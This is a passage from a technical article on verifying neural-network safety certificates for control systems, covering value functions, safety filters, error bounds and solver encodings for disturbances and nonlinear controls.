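| Robot arm | 6 | linear | 853.8 | 15 | 5.5 | 40% |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how long the final proof takes. The robot arm has the most states, but its proof took 5.5 seconds, while the proof for the pole on a cart, which has four states, took almost three minutes. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinear dynamics, which break the stacked network into more linear pieces. The arm was difficult in another way, because its verifier found a leftover counterexample 14 times before the 15th call succeeded.

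The last column gives the share of safe states that the certified set contains. Yang and colleagues count a state as safe if a 100-step simulation under the fixed policy violates no constraint. A state that fails this test but would be safe under a better policy isn't counted as safe, so the column doesn't measure how many safe states are lost through the choice of policy.

An earlier project had trained a value network for the robot dog without verification and used it on a real robot. Yang and colleagues found a simulated run that starts in a state this network classifies as safe but ends in a violation. Their verified network classifies every state in the run as unsafe.

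None of the models has a disturbance, and the control policy is fixed, so the proofs concern a system in which neither player makes any decisions.

The tasks have since become a benchmark in a yearly contest for network verifiers. Counterexamples are usually easier to find than proofs, and the results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) fit this pattern. On one instance with a counterexample, five tools found it in 3 to 15 seconds. On another instance, which had no counterexample, only three tools completed the proof, in 8 to 17 seconds.

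### What made the proofs feasible

Training first fits the network to the discounted equation, then uses gradient methods to find counterexamples and corrects the network on them, and finally calls the MILP solver. Yang and colleagues encountered slow proofs, an inefficient search and a shrinking safe set, and added one technique to address each.

*Activation pattern alignment* shortens the proofs. In the first stage, the program shifts each training state by a small random amount and penalises every neuron that is on for one of the two states and off for the other. The resulting dynamics network has about a fifth as many linear pieces, and the value network about a quarter. Proof time grows roughly in proportion to the number of pieces. Without any such penalty, the unicycle's proof took 2,598 seconds instead of 11.6, and the proofs for the quadrotor, the pole and the robot dog exceeded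 the two-hour limit. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, also helped a lot. It led to even faster proofs than alignment on three tasks, but the quadrotor's proof took 141 seconds, compared with 2.9 with alignment.

*Boundary-guided backtracking* improves the search for counterexamples. Most counterexamples lie just inside the boundary of the certified set, because the state can't move far in one time step. A plain gradient search goes straight to the boundary and gets stuck at a point that may not be a counterexample. The new method changes the search direction so that the search continues along the boundary. On the unicycle, this cut fine-tuning time from 3,964 seconds to 175. On the robot arm, both older search methods reached the limit of 100,000 iterations without success.

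The third technique, *entering state regularisation*, keeps the certified set from shrinking. Correcting a network on counterexamples tends to lower V everywhere, and a V that is negative everywhere passes every check but certifies nothing. If a state outside the set satisfies the constraints and moves into the set in one step, adding it breaks neither condition, so the program raises V at such states. The share of safe states kept rose from 1% to 40% for the pole on a cart and from zero to 40% for the robot arm. Raising V at random states worked equally well on the arm but took three times as many iterations.

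Without any of the three techniques, verification timed out on the pole, the point mass and the robot dog, and the robot arm's certified set was empty.

### Adding the disturbance

To include a disturbance, a fixed-policy query needs only one more variable. Yang and colleagues write this out for an additive error Δ in the predicted next state. The solver looks for x and Δ with

V(x) ≥ 0, V(F(x) + Δ) ≤ 0, and Δ no larger than a given bound.

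If the bound applies to each component of Δ, or to the sum of their absolute values, the constraints are linear and the query is still a MILP. They haven't run this version.

The disturbance can change the result even for a simple system. With the single-neuron network, full braking and a time step of 0.1, the state x1 = −1.11, x2 = 2 starts with V = 0.11. Without a disturbance, V falls to 0.01 after one step and the state passes the check. With d = 0.25, the cart is slightly faster after the step, so V falls to −0.015 and the state is a counterexample.

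The proof will probably take longer, partly because of the extra variables. A larger range of next states also loosens the bounds on the second copy of the value network, so more of its neurons need a binary variable.

The same variable could account for the difference between an imitation network and the original dynamics, if Δ covers the worst imitation error. That requires a proven bound on the error over the whole box, not just a small average error on test data.

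### Running a different controller

A passed check guarantees safety for the system under π, but not under a different controller running by itself, even from a state with V ≥ 0. Yet few designers want to run π all the time, since a policy chosen for safety may perform the task slowly or poorly.

The usual solution is a safety filter. At each step, the filter predicts the next state under the main controller's proposed control. If V is at least zero at that state, the filter allows the control; otherwise, it applies π(x). Clement and colleagues prove that the system then stays in the certified set forever, whatever the main controller proposes. This holds because the filter either checks that the next state is in the set or applies π, which has been proven to keep the system there.

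In continuous time, the filter doesn't have to use π. The proof shows that every state with V ≥ 0 has at least one control that satisfies the safety inequality, and π(x) is just one such control. Zhang and colleagues describe a filter that picks the satisfying control closest to the proposed one. Beside the tree trunk, such a filter would replace the sharp turn with nearly straight flight, and it would leave the steering law's commands unchanged wherever they are harmless.

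With a disturbance, V has to stay at least zero for every allowed d, so predicting one next state is no longer enough. For control-affine dynamics in continuous time, this condition is still a single linear inequality in u at the current state. In discrete time, the filter would have to solve a small verification problem at every step or use a conservative bound.

Clement and colleagues tested their filter on a small racing car, using a standard linear controller clipped to the actuator limits as π. They recorded no safety violations in simulation or on a real track that was new to the car. But their theorem assumes that the verified network matches the car's true motion under π everywhere in the certified set. They have not proved this for the real car, so the track result is experimental evidence and does not follow from the theorem.

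## Time-dependent tubes and invariant sets

The safety filter for the racing car relies on a set that the car never has to leave. In a DeepReach-style network, by contrast, the value function depends on the time left, and the guarantee ends at T. The two guarantees need different conditions, and therefore different queries.

### Two sets of conditions

For a tube, V(t, x) must satisfy, for every t from 0 to T,

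V(t, x) ≤ g(x), and ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V) ≥ 0 wherever V(t, x) ≥ 0.

For an invariant set, V depends on the state alone, and the conditions are

V(x) ≤ g(x), and H(x, ∇V) ≥ −αV(x) wherever V(x) ≥ 0.

Instead of the second inequality for the invariant set, one can require H ≥ 0 and ∇V ≠ 0 only on the boundary, where V(x) = 0.

The tube conditions are those of a subsolution, except that the second condition applies only where V ≥ 0. If the state starts where V > 0, a control that attains the maximum in H keeps V from falling, so the state stays out of the avoided set until time T. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) gives this argument for systems without a disturbance.

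For the invariant set, the same control keeps V′ at or above −αV. The derivative of e^(αs)V is e^(αs)(V′ + αV), which is therefore nonnegative, so V(s) ≥ V(0)e^(−αs). This lower bound is always positive, so the guarantee has no time limit.

Both proofs assume that the system starts where V > 0. If it starts where V is exactly zero, it can leave the set V ≥ 0 even though the condition holds. For example, if x′ = 1 and V = −x², the set V ≥ 0 is the single point x = 0. The gradient is zero there, so H is zero and the condition holds, but the system leaves the point immediately. Requiring a nonzero gradient wherever V = 0 rules this out.

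As in the method of Zhang and colleagues, checking the boundary is enough because a trajectory has to cross it to leave the set. If H is positive there, some control makes V increase against every disturbance. If H is only zero, the conclusion needs Nagumo's theorem, a standard result on invariant sets, which also requires sufficiently regular dynamics. The requirement that ∇V be nonzero on the boundary matters here too. With x′ = −1 and V = x³, the rate of change of V is −3x², which is zero at the boundary x = 0, but the system still crosses it. A solver that proves H > 0 on the boundary also proves that ∇V is nonzero there, since H is zero whenever ∇V is.

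### What α changes

With α = 0, V may not decrease anywhere in the certified set, so every smaller set V ≥ c, with c positive, must also be invariant. Many good certificates fail this condition. Suppose the level x of a tank must stay between 0 and 1 and settles towards 0.8, following x′ = 0.8 − x. The interval is invariant because the level rises at 0 and falls at 1. A natural candidate is V = x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.8, the level moves away from 0.5, so V decreases and the check with α = 0 fails.

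With α = 0.2 the margin is

(1 − 2x)(0.8 − x) + 0.2x(1 − x) = 0.2(3x − 2)²,

which is never negative, so the same V passes. The certified set hasn't changed, and neither has the time limit. Only the demand on the interior is weaker.

As α grows, the condition on the whole region approaches the condition on the boundary. If the set V ≥ 0 is bounded and H is positive on V = 0, a large enough α exists. Near the boundary H is still positive, and farther inside V has a positive minimum, so α only has to exceed the fastest rate at which V falls divided by that minimum. But if H is negative at any point where V = 0, no α works. When a check fails, a larger α may be enough if V is well above zero at the counterexample, but if V is zero there, V itself has to change.

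A similar constant, γ, appears in the runtime filter, which picks the control closest to the proposed one. Jang and Xiao require the chosen control to satisfy ∂V/∂t + ∇V·f ≥ −γV. If V meets the tube conditions, at least one control satisfies this inequality for any γ ≥ 0, so the designer can tune γ without a new proof. The filter intervenes early and smoothly when γ is small, and only once V is almost zero when γ is large.

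### After the horizon

A tube guarantees safety only up to its horizon T, so it can include states from which a crash just after T is unavoidable. For example, the cart at x1 = 0.5 with speed 1 has a positive value for every horizon shorter than 2/3, although no control can keep it from hitting the wall under the worst disturbance.

Restarting the clock does not help by itself. The new guarantee requires V(0, x) ≥ 0 at the state the system has reached, and the tube conditions don't provide that. One more query can. Fix a time s between 0 and T, and search for a state with

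V(s, x) ≥ 0 and V(0, x) < 0.

If no counterexample exists, a system that starts with V(0, x) ≥ 0 has V(s, x) ≥ 0 after s time units, and therefore V(0, x) ≥ 0 at its new state. The controller can then reset the clock and repeat this indefinitely. The cart's exact value function passes with T = 3 and s = 1/3 for speeds up to 2, because a cart at speed 2 needs 2.67 time units to stop and V no longer changes once the time left exceeds that. A learned V is less likely to pass, because an error that puts V(0, x) slightly below V(s, x) near the boundary is enough to produce a counterexample.

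The usual way to get an invariant set from a tube is to let the horizon grow. *ORN-CBF* (2025) propagates the value function backward in time until it stops changing, and trains a network on the limit. *GUARDIAN* defines the largest safe set in discrete time, with disturbances, as the set where the limit of the finite-horizon values is nonnegative. Convergence may take arbitrarily long. The cart's value settles after x2/0.75 time units, so no single horizon is long enough for all speeds. But if verification shows that the final V(x) meets the conditions for an invariant set, the guarantee holds even if the computation that produced V stopped before converging.

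### The queries side by side

| | Tube | Invariant set, whole region | Invariant set, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables, apart from d | t and x | x | x |
| Violation of the rate condition | V ≥ 0 and ∂V/∂t + H < 0 | V ≥ 0 and H + αV < 0 | V = 0, and H < 0 or ∇V = 0 |
| Violation of the constraint | V(t, x) > g(x) | V(x) > g(x) | V(x) > g(x) |
| Cells to check, three states, 100 per axis | 100 million | 1 million | tens of thousands |
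| Length of the guarantee | until T | unlimited | unlimited |

The cell counts are for the rate condition on a uniform grid. Real solvers split the domain unevenly, but time still adds a dimension. The boundary V = 0 has one dimension fewer than the state space. A solver that cannot handle this equation can search a thin shell 0 ≤ V ≤ c instead. If H ≥ 0 throughout the shell, V cannot decrease across it, and the gradient requirement is also unnecessary for starting states with V > 0.

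The exact value function equals g at time T, but a safety certificate only has to satisfy V(T, x) ≤ g(x). The constraint query already covers this, so the terminal condition needs no separate query. The designer can also remove the constraint query by building V ≤ g into the network. Givens and colleagues do this by defining V as g(x) − (T − t)·softplus(N(t, x)), where N is the raw network output and softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) is always positive. For any weights, V equals g at time T and is less than g at earlier times. For an invariant set, defining V as g(x) − softplus(N(x)) also keeps V below g.

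The HJI equation for a tube contains min{0, H}, but the tube conditions contain only H. Both forms are sound. The inequality ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} ≥ 0 requires both ∂V/∂t + H ≥ 0 and ∂V/∂t ≥ 0. The second requirement means that V at a fixed state never decreases with time, so V(t, x) ≤ V(T, x), and checking V ≤ g at time T is enough. The query encodes the minimum as an "or", so the solver searches for a point where ∂V/∂t + H is negative or ∂V/∂t is negative. The form with H alone requires V ≤ g at all times but accepts more functions, including some that decrease with time. If the network's design guarantees V ≤ g, including the minimum only makes the check harder to pass.

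### One inequality or two

A safety proof needs the inequalities to hold in one direction only, so V can be far too low and still satisfy them. When Givens and colleagues trained a network with only a penalty on the unsafe side, it classified every state as unsafe. They had to add a term that pulls at least one of the two inequalities towards equality.

However, one-sided conditions still allow good certificates. Jang and Xiao prove that, without a disturbance, the true value at any safe state is the least upper bound of the values that valid certificates give it. Every state with a positive true value therefore belongs to the certified set of some smooth V, though training may not find that V.

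Training on the equation itself carries a risk that the usual loss hides. Jang and Xiao show that if a function satisfies the equation except at kinks, and there is no disturbance, it lies at or above the true value. Suppose a drone will reach a wall at time T and can move sideways at a speed of up to 1. The gap in the wall is too narrow, so the clearance on arrival at sideways position y is −0.1 − |y|, which is negative everywhere. Only the arrival counts, so the equation is ∂V/∂t + |∂V/∂y| = 0. The function

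V = (T − t) − 0.1 − |y|

has the correct final values and satisfies the equation everywhere except on the line y = 0. Half a time unit before arrival it gives the drone at y = 0 a value of 0.4, although the best achievable clearance is −0.1.

The one-sided inequality also misses this if it isn't checked at the kink, so a ReLU network needs the separate check where its linear pieces meet. A smooth network can have a very narrow rounded ridge instead of a sharp one. At the top of the ridge, ∂V/∂y is zero and ∂V/∂t is about −1, so the residual is about −1. Random samples may never land in that strip, but a solver's search covers it.

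On four systems with 3 to 13 state variables, Givens and colleagues found that networks trained with the usual loss violated the one-sided inequalities at 25% to 52% of sampled points, while their own networks violated them at 1% to 3%. They train towards ∂V/∂t + H ≥ ε instead of zero, and prove that the exact solution of this stricter problem lies at most ε(T − t) below the true value. With ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, as in three of their systems, this gap is at most 0.02. The margin also covers modelling errors. If a solver proved the stricter inequality for a model whose H was within ε of the true H, the certificate would hold for the true system.

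What a one-sided proof cannot do is show that a state is unsafe. For that, V also has to be bounded from the other side, which requires the residual to be small in both directions. Suppose that everywhere

|V(T, x) − g(x)| ≤ ε₁ and |∂V/∂t + min{0, H}| ≤ ε₂.

Lower V by ε₁ + ε₂(T − t). This leaves the gradient and H unchanged, raises the time derivative by ε₂ and lowers the final values by ε₁. The result satisfies the one-sided conditions, so it lies at or below the true value. Raising V by the same amount gives a function at or above the true value. V is therefore within

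ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

of the true value. States where V exceeds this bound are safe, states where V is below its negative are unsafe, and those in between remain undecided.

### CARe

In CARe, Solanki and colleagues prove this bound with a longer procedure. Their network has a layer that adds powers of the inputs, such as t² and x², before the 16 sine neurons. Training starts at the final time and extends the horizon backward whenever the largest sampled error is below the threshold. Because the worst point determines the certified bound, the loss includes the largest error in each batch as well as the average. After finding a counterexample, the program draws a tenth of the new training samples from the region around it.

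Bounding both errors from above and below takes four searches. Safety alone requires only two, one for final values that are too high and one for a residual that is too negative.

The run on the undisturbed double integrator has a horizon of 1. In the first round ε₁ was 0.015 and ε₂ was 0.285, which add up to 0.30.

| Round | Total bound ε | Training (s) | Verification (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
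| 1 | 0.30 | 837 | 1,367 | certified |
| 2 | 0.27 | none | 22 | counterexample |
| 3 | 0.27 | 181 | 2,735 | certified |
| 4 | 0.243 | none | 5,537 | certified |
| 5 | 0.2187 | none | 237 | counterexample |

The reported training times total 17 minutes, and the verification times total 2 hours 45 minutes. Round 4 needed no new training, so the network from round 3 was already better than its certificate guaranteed.

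Almost all of the bound comes from the residual, and that part grows with the horizon. If the residual stayed at 0.285 and T were 10 instead of 1, the bound would be 0.015 + 2.85 = 2.865. The network from round 4 would have a bound of about 2.3, assuming the same 95-to-5 split between ε₂ and ε₁. Either bound would make the certificate useless, because g only varies between −0.5 and 1.5 over the range of the published plot, where positions and speeds run from −1 to 1. Keeping the bound at 0.243 over ten time units would require a residual of about 0.024, roughly a tenth of the round 4 network's residual, and the last attempt to reduce that residual by 10% failed.

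The linear growth comes from a worst-case argument in which the residual is at its largest at every moment of a trajectory. A larger network would lower ε₂, but dReal's running time limits the network's size.

### Bounds for an unlimited horizon

Discounting removes the horizon T from the error bound. In their 2026 paper, Solanki and colleagues weight costs s time units ahead by e^(−λs), which adds a term λW to the equation for the value W. Lowering W by a constant c lowers this term by λc, so a shift of ε/λ offsets a residual of ε. The error is therefore at most the larger of ε/λ and the error in the initial values. For their certified residual of 0.1 and λ = 1, this gives a bound of 0.1 for any horizon.

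A time limit remains, though. In their example, a cart that first enters the target after s time units has a total cost of magnitude at most 0.5e^(−s). With an error bound of 0.1, the learned W must be below −0.1 for the certificate to prove that a state can reach the target. Even a perfect W is that low only if the cart can enter the target within about 1.6 time units. A smaller λ discounts later entries less, but makes the error bound larger.

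For invariant sets, a positive α similarly limits the effect of a small verification error. Suppose a check establishes only H ≥ −αV − δ, for a small positive δ, wherever V ≥ −δ/α. Then V can fall below zero, but never below −δ/α, because at that level the permitted rate of fall is zero. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the constraint function g never falls below −0.05, so moving the wall 0.05 closer in the definition of g restores the guarantee for all time. With α = 0, V has no such lower bound, and an error of δ can accumulate without limit.

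A third approach measures the residual against a running cost. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, considers the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the counterpart of the HJI equation with no disturbance. The task is to bring a system to rest at the lowest total cost, where the running cost is Q(x) for the state plus a penalty on control effort. If the residual is at most εQ(x) in magnitude at every state, the learned value is within a fraction ε of the true one, because the error accumulated along a trajectory is at most ε times the accumulated cost.

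An absolute bound on the residual is not enough here. Liu gives the example x′ = −x, where x shrinks exponentially and the true total cost is finite. A residual proportional to 1/|log|x|| can be arbitrarily small, but it decays only like 1/t along the trajectory, so its integral is infinite.

Using α,β-CROWN, Liu certified a 100-neuron network for a pendulum to within 0.13% in 27 seconds, and an 800-neuron network to within 0.014% in 654 seconds. These bounds are far tighter than CARe's, but the problem is also easier because the system has two state variables and no time input, disturbance or control limits. The method does not carry over directly to safety games because they have no running cost, and with Q = 0 the condition would require a residual of exactly zero.

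### The edge of the searched box

A solver proves the inequalities only inside the box of states it searches, but the proofs for tubes and invariant sets follow a trajectory that may leave the box.

Suppose the cart's track has a second wall at −4, so that g is the smaller of 1 − x1 and x1 + 4, and the queries search the box of positions from −3 to 1 and speeds from −2 to 2. Let V be 1 − x1 − x2² for positive speeds and 1 − x1 otherwise, capped at 1. This V satisfies every condition in the box for any positive α. But a cart at x1 = −2.9 moving left at speed 2 has V = 1 and leaves the box after about 0.05 time units. It needs 1.6 units to stop, even with the disturbance helping, and the second wall is only 1.1 units away, so it crashes even though the queries found no counterexample.

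The gap is just as serious for error bounds. For example, if x′ = 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, with no cost and λ = 1, then the true W is zero and the equation is W = ∂W/∂x. The function W = 5e^x also solves this equation, so its residual is zero throughout the interval, but its error is at least 5. This can happen because every trajectory leaves the interval at x = 1, where no boundary condition fixes W.

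The simplest exit condition is that V is negative on every face of the box. A trajectory must then cross V = 0 before reaching a face, and the rate condition prevents that. The query searches each face for a state with V ≥ 0, and for the cart it returns a state at x1 = −3. Alternatively, the designer can include the faces in the avoided set by making g zero there. The requirement V ≤ g then covers the exit condition, but it also excludes states whose trajectories would have left the box harmlessly. An angle that wraps around has no faces, so it needs no check.

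A weaker condition lets the certified set touch a face, provided that the system cannot cross it. If n is the outward direction at a face, then at every state on that face with V ≥ 0 there must be

a u in U such that, for every d in D, n·f(x, u, d) ≤ 0 and ∇V·f(x, u, d) ≥ −αV.

The same u must satisfy both inequalities, so checking corner points separately is no longer exact, and the query needs an extra row in Farkas' lemma. Under a fixed policy, the two inequalities can be checked separately. This condition cannot help on the cart's left face, because the position changes at rate x2 regardless of the control, so V must be negative there for every leftward speed.

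For tubes, another option is to leave a margin at the edge of the box. If each state variable's rate of change has a known bound, a trajectory that starts far enough from the edge stays inside until T. Jang and Xiao use the same reasoning to show that distant obstacles cannot affect the value. For T = 1, the cart's speed changes by at most 1.25, so if the box covers speeds up to 2, the guarantee holds for initial speeds up to 0.75, given enough room in position. For T = 10, the box would have to extend 12.5 beyond the initial speeds. No finite margin is enough for an invariant set, because its trajectories must stay inside for all time.

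Published work varies widely on this point:

| Work | Treatment of the edge |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, stability in continuous time | the query includes the inward-pointing condition |
| Li and colleagues, stability in discrete time | the query requires the next state to be in the box |
| Li and colleagues, barrier functions | assumes that the box contains the whole set V ≥ 0 |
| Liu (2026) | assumes that the certified set stays clear of the edge |
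| Givens and colleagues | assume the inequalities on the whole state space, but sample a box |
| Solanki and colleagues, CARe | no condition stated |
| Solanki and colleagues (2026), Bellman residual | assumes that no control can take the state out in one time step |
| Solanki and colleagues (2026), equation residual | no condition stated |

The assumption for barrier functions is stronger than necessary. If V is negative on all faces, it can be positive again somewhere outside, since no trajectory from inside can get there. In discrete time a system can jump over a face, so checking the faces is not enough and the query has to test the next state.

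The omission affects both certified runs on the double integrator. In CARe, the solver bounds the residual on a domain X, but the error bound compares value functions whose trajectories may leave X. If X is the plotted square and the control limit is 1, the speed can change by 1 within the horizon, so only states at rest are certain to keep their speed within range. The 2026 run bounds the residual on a square, but a cart at the right edge with positive speed leaves it at once. Its theorem turns that residual into an error bound without fixing the value at the edge, which is the step that fails for 5e^x. The proof covers the residual but not the error, although the learned function's close match with a separate numerical solution suggests that it is accurate.

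## Dynamics for which corner points are not enough

The corner-point method requires that, at a fixed state, the rate of change of V is a constant plus a linear term in the control u and a linear term in the disturbance d. This condition fails if the control multiplies the disturbance, if an input enters through a nonlinear function such as a cosine, or if time is discrete.

Testing only corners is always sound for the control set but can be unsound for the disturbance set. Every corner of the control set is an allowed control, so if one corner works against every disturbance, the safety condition holds. The test may still reject good certificates, because a control that is not at a corner might work where the corners fail. For the disturbance, suppose x' = d² − 0.5 with |d| ≤ 1, the states x ≤ 0 are to be avoided, and V = x. At both corners x grows at a rate of 0.5, but at d = 0 it falls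 at the same rate, so testing only the corners misses the violation. Making d a solver variable that ranges over its whole set avoids this error, but the same fix does not work for the control.

### Control multiplied by disturbance

Imagine a drone at distance x from a wall, with V = x. A breeze carries it away from the wall at a speed of 0.5. Its only thruster is loose, so at setting u it pushes the drone by ud, where d is unknown:

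x' = 0.5 + ud, |u| ≤ 1, |d| ≤ 1.

The worst disturbance always turns the thruster's push toward the wall, so the guaranteed rate is 0.5 − |u|. The best choice is to switch the thruster off (u = 0), which guarantees a rate of 0.5. At the corners u = −1 and u = 1, the guaranteed rate is only −0.5, so a check that tests each corner against its own worst disturbance, though sound, rejects a valid V and is therefore incomplete.

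For additive disturbances, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the safety check as a minimum over boundary states of a maximum over u of a minimum over d. They then move the disturbance term outside the maximum, because it is the same for every u. This step fails when the dynamics contain a product of u and d, because the worst d then depends on u and the term has to stay inside.

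An exact repair exists if the margin m is affine in u for each fixed d, and affine in d for each fixed u. Let v₁, …, v_k be the corners of the control set and w₁, …, w_l those of the disturbance set. For a fixed u the worst disturbance is at a corner, so the guaranteed margin is

max over u, min over j, of m(x, u, wⱼ).

The smallest number in a list is also the smallest weighted average of the list. The minimum over j therefore equals the minimum of Σ μⱼ m(x, u, wⱼ) over all weights μⱼ ≥ 0 that add up to 1. This sum is affine in u and linear in the weights, and both range over bounded convex sets. Under these conditions von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places:

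min over μ, max over u, of Σ μⱼ m(x, u, wⱼ).

Now the weights are fixed before u, the sum is affine in u, and its maximum is at a corner. The query is to find a state x with V(x) ≥ 0 and weights μ such that

Σ μⱼ m(x, vᵢ, wⱼ) < 0 for every i from 1 to k.

The test is sound and complete. If the control set is described by linear inequalities, Farkas' lemma gives the same test with one multiplier for each disturbance corner.

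For the drone, let μ₁ be the weight on d = −1 and μ₂ the weight on d = 1. The two inequalities are 0.5 + (μ₂ − μ₁) < 0 and 0.5 − (μ₂ − μ₁) < 0. Adding them gives 1 < 0, so no weights satisfy both and V passes. If the breeze instead blows toward the wall at 0.1, the weights μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.5 make both sums equal to −0.1. This counterexample is correct, since the drone drifts into the wall even with the thruster off.

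A weighted average of disturbance corners is itself an allowed disturbance if the disturbance set is convex. In that case the programmer can skip the weights and declare a single variable d, shared by all the control corners. Shared variables produced a false proof for the rate (u − d)², so it is worth comparing the options on the drone, with c as the speed of the breeze:

| Disturbance in the query | Rate it computes | c = 0.5 (V is valid) | c = −0.1 (V is invalid) |
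|---|---|---|---|
| a separate d for each control corner | c − 1 | false alarm | counterexample |
| one shared d, equal to −1 or 1 | c + 1 | proof | false proof |
| one shared d, anywhere from −1 to 1 | c | proof | counterexample |

The exact version also needs a convex control set. If the thruster can only be at −1 or 1, it cannot be switched off and the true rate at c = 0.5 is −0.5, but the shared query still returns a proof. An on/off actuator therefore needs a separate d for each setting. With additive disturbances, convexity did not matter because the interior of the control set had no effect on H.

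Explicit weights are useful when the disturbance ranges over a list of possible models. The derivation needs only that the rate be affine in u for each model, however the models differ. Suppose a payload has a mass of either 1 or 2, so that a force u produces an acceleration of u or u/2. Equal weights give an average of 0.75u. A single payload of mass 1.5 would give about 0.67u, so the query must average the rates, not the masses.

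With this repair, the solver must handle products of the weights, or of d, with functions of the state. Not every product of u and d requires the repair. For example, if a brake delivers between 75% and 125% of the commanded force, it contributes au(1 + d) to the rate, with |d| ≤ 0.25. The best u is still at full strength, because the disturbance can weaken the brake but never reverse it.

### Only the reachable velocities matter

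A control can also enter the dynamics through a curve. Take a boat with a speed of 1 and a heading u that can be at most 1 radian (57°) to either side of straight ahead. A current pushes it back at 0.8:

x1' = cos u − 0.8, x2' = sin u, |u| ≤ 1.

Let V = x1, so the boat must not drift back past x1 = 0. At either corner, V changes at a rate of 0.54 − 0.8 = −0.26, but steering straight ahead gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The corner check again rejects a valid certificate, so it is incomplete but still sound here.

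The rate of change of V is the product of its gradient and the velocity, so H depends on the control only through the set of velocities it can produce. Because the rate is linear in the velocity, it has the same maximum over this set as over the set's convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its points, so only the hull's extreme points can matter. With control-affine dynamics, the velocity set is a linear image of the control set, shifted by the drift, so the corners of the control set produce all the extreme points. The boat's velocities form an arc, and every point of an arc is extreme, so the corners of its control set are not enough.

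(This reasoning extends to additive disturbances but not to products. For the loose thruster, u = 0 leads to the single velocity 0.5, whereas u = 1 lets the disturbance pick any velocity from −0.5 to 1.5. Pooling the velocities of all controls would hide the fact that u = 0 takes the choice away from the disturbance.)

Corner points are still enough for some inputs that enter the dynamics nonlinearly. The taxiing aircraft in *GUARDIAN* has a rudder angle φ between −12° and 12° and turns at a rate of (v/ℓ)tan φ. Its speed v is 5 m/s and its wheelbase ℓ is 5 m, so the turn rate in radians per second is tan φ. The programmer can define a new control w = tan φ, which ranges from −0.2126 to 0.2126 and enters linearly. The controller then recovers the angle as arctan w. Because tan φ increases with φ over this range, the endpoints for w correspond to the endpoints for φ.

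The substitution also works for a function that is not monotone, as long as the input appears nowhere else. For x' = 0.5 − u² with |u| ≤ 1, the new control w = u² ranges from 0 to 1. Its endpoint w = 0 corresponds to u = 0, so checking only u = −1 and u = 1 would miss it.

Corner points are also enough for products of two control inputs if each input has its own limits. For example, a car whose driver sets both the speed v and the steering variable w turns at a rate proportional to vw. If w is fixed, the rate is affine in v, so one of v's limits gives a rate at least as high as any value between them. The same holds for w when v is fixed, so the maximum is reached at a corner of the box. This argument fails when the inputs share a limit. If u₁ and u₂ are nonnegative and add up to at most 1, the product u₁u₂ is zero at all three corners of the allowed region but reaches 0.25 when both inputs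 are 0.5.

### Interior controls

The boat's heading appears in both a cosine and a sine, so no single substitution makes the dynamics linear. The programmer can still get an exact encoding by adding the stationary points, where the derivative with respect to u is zero. For a gradient (p1, p2), the boat's contribution p1 cos u + p2 sin u is largest when the boat points along the gradient, where it equals the gradient's length. A counterexample is then a state with V ≥ 0 at which the condition fails at both corners and, if the gradient's direction lies within the steering range (p1 > 0 and |p2| ≤ 1.557p1), √(p1² + p2²) − 0.8p1 is also negative.

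When the stationary points have no convenient formula, the solver can search for them. Kang and colleagues do this for polynomial systems by adding the control and its multipliers as variables, together with the standard optimality conditions (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, or KKT, conditions). For one input with the limit u² ≤ 1 and a contribution of au, the conditions are

a = 2ζu, ζ ≥ 0, ζ(u² − 1) = 0.

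If a is nonzero, ζ must be nonzero too, so u is −1 or 1 and has the same sign as a. For a box with m inputs, this encoding needs 2m extra variables instead of a list of 2^m corners. It also handles ellipsoids and other convex control sets with curved edges. Kang and colleagues replace the sine and cosine of a state variable with new variables s and c, where s² + c² = 1, which keeps the whole problem polynomial. They state that the method is limited to low-dimensional systems because the semidefinite programs it requires grow quickly.

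The paper's dynamics are control-affine, so every solution of the optimality conditions is a true maximum. For dynamics that are nonlinear in the control u, this holds only if the rate is concave in u. With the rate u² − 0.5, the point u = 0 satisfies the conditions with ζ = 0, although it minimizes the rate. The solver would return this point as a counterexample and reject a value function that meets the safety condition at both corners. The encoding would still be sound, because the best control in a box always satisfies the optimality conditions. If the solver finds no counterexample, the best control therefore meets the safety condition.

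A cruder option is to divide the control set and test a list of interior points. Every added control is admissible, so adding more can only make the check more complete. For the boat, every heading in the range is within 0.25 radians of one of the five headings −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If the ideal heading is in range, the best of the five achieves at least cos 0.25, or 97%, of the ideal contribution. The list grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The programmer can also use the subdivision to check whether a returned state is a false alarm. If an upper bound on the guaranteed rate is negative on every piece of the control set, no control works at that state and the counterexample is real.

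Small nonlinearities can be treated as part of the disturbance. Samanipour and Poonawala (2026), in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, fix a control law and approximate the resulting motion by a piecewise-linear model plus an error that lies in a polytope. The gradient of V is constant on each piece, so the error's effect is linear and it is enough to check the polytope's corners. They then check the barrier against the original dynamics. If it fails, they enlarge the error set locally and compute a new barrier.

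For the aircraft's rudder, the same approach replaces tan φ with φ plus an error of at most 0.0031. This lowers the guaranteed turn rate by 3%, from 0.2126 to 0.2063. The loss would be far larger for the boat, because cosine is far from linear over a range of 2 radians.

Numerical optimisation at each state can also find interior inputs. Yang and colleagues use it in their policy iteration for games with general dynamics f(x, u, d). Under their assumptions of strong convexity and concavity, the optimal pair is unique and varies continuously with the gradient. A proof could use a control found this way as a fixed policy, but the disturbance would have to remain a variable, because if the optimiser missed the worst disturbance, the proof could overlook a counterexample.

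### Making the control part of the state

Any continuous-time system becomes control-affine if its control turns into a state variable and the new input is the control's rate of change. For the boat, the heading u joins the state, and the new input is the turn rate ω with |ω| ≤ r. The value function now depends on x1, x2 and u, and

H = ∇ₓV·f(x, u) + r|∂V/∂u|,

where ∇ₓV contains the derivatives with respect to position only. The cosine and sine are functions of the state, and the endpoints of ω are exact. (At the ends of the steering range, ω must not point outward, so the edge condition for a face of the searched box applies there.)

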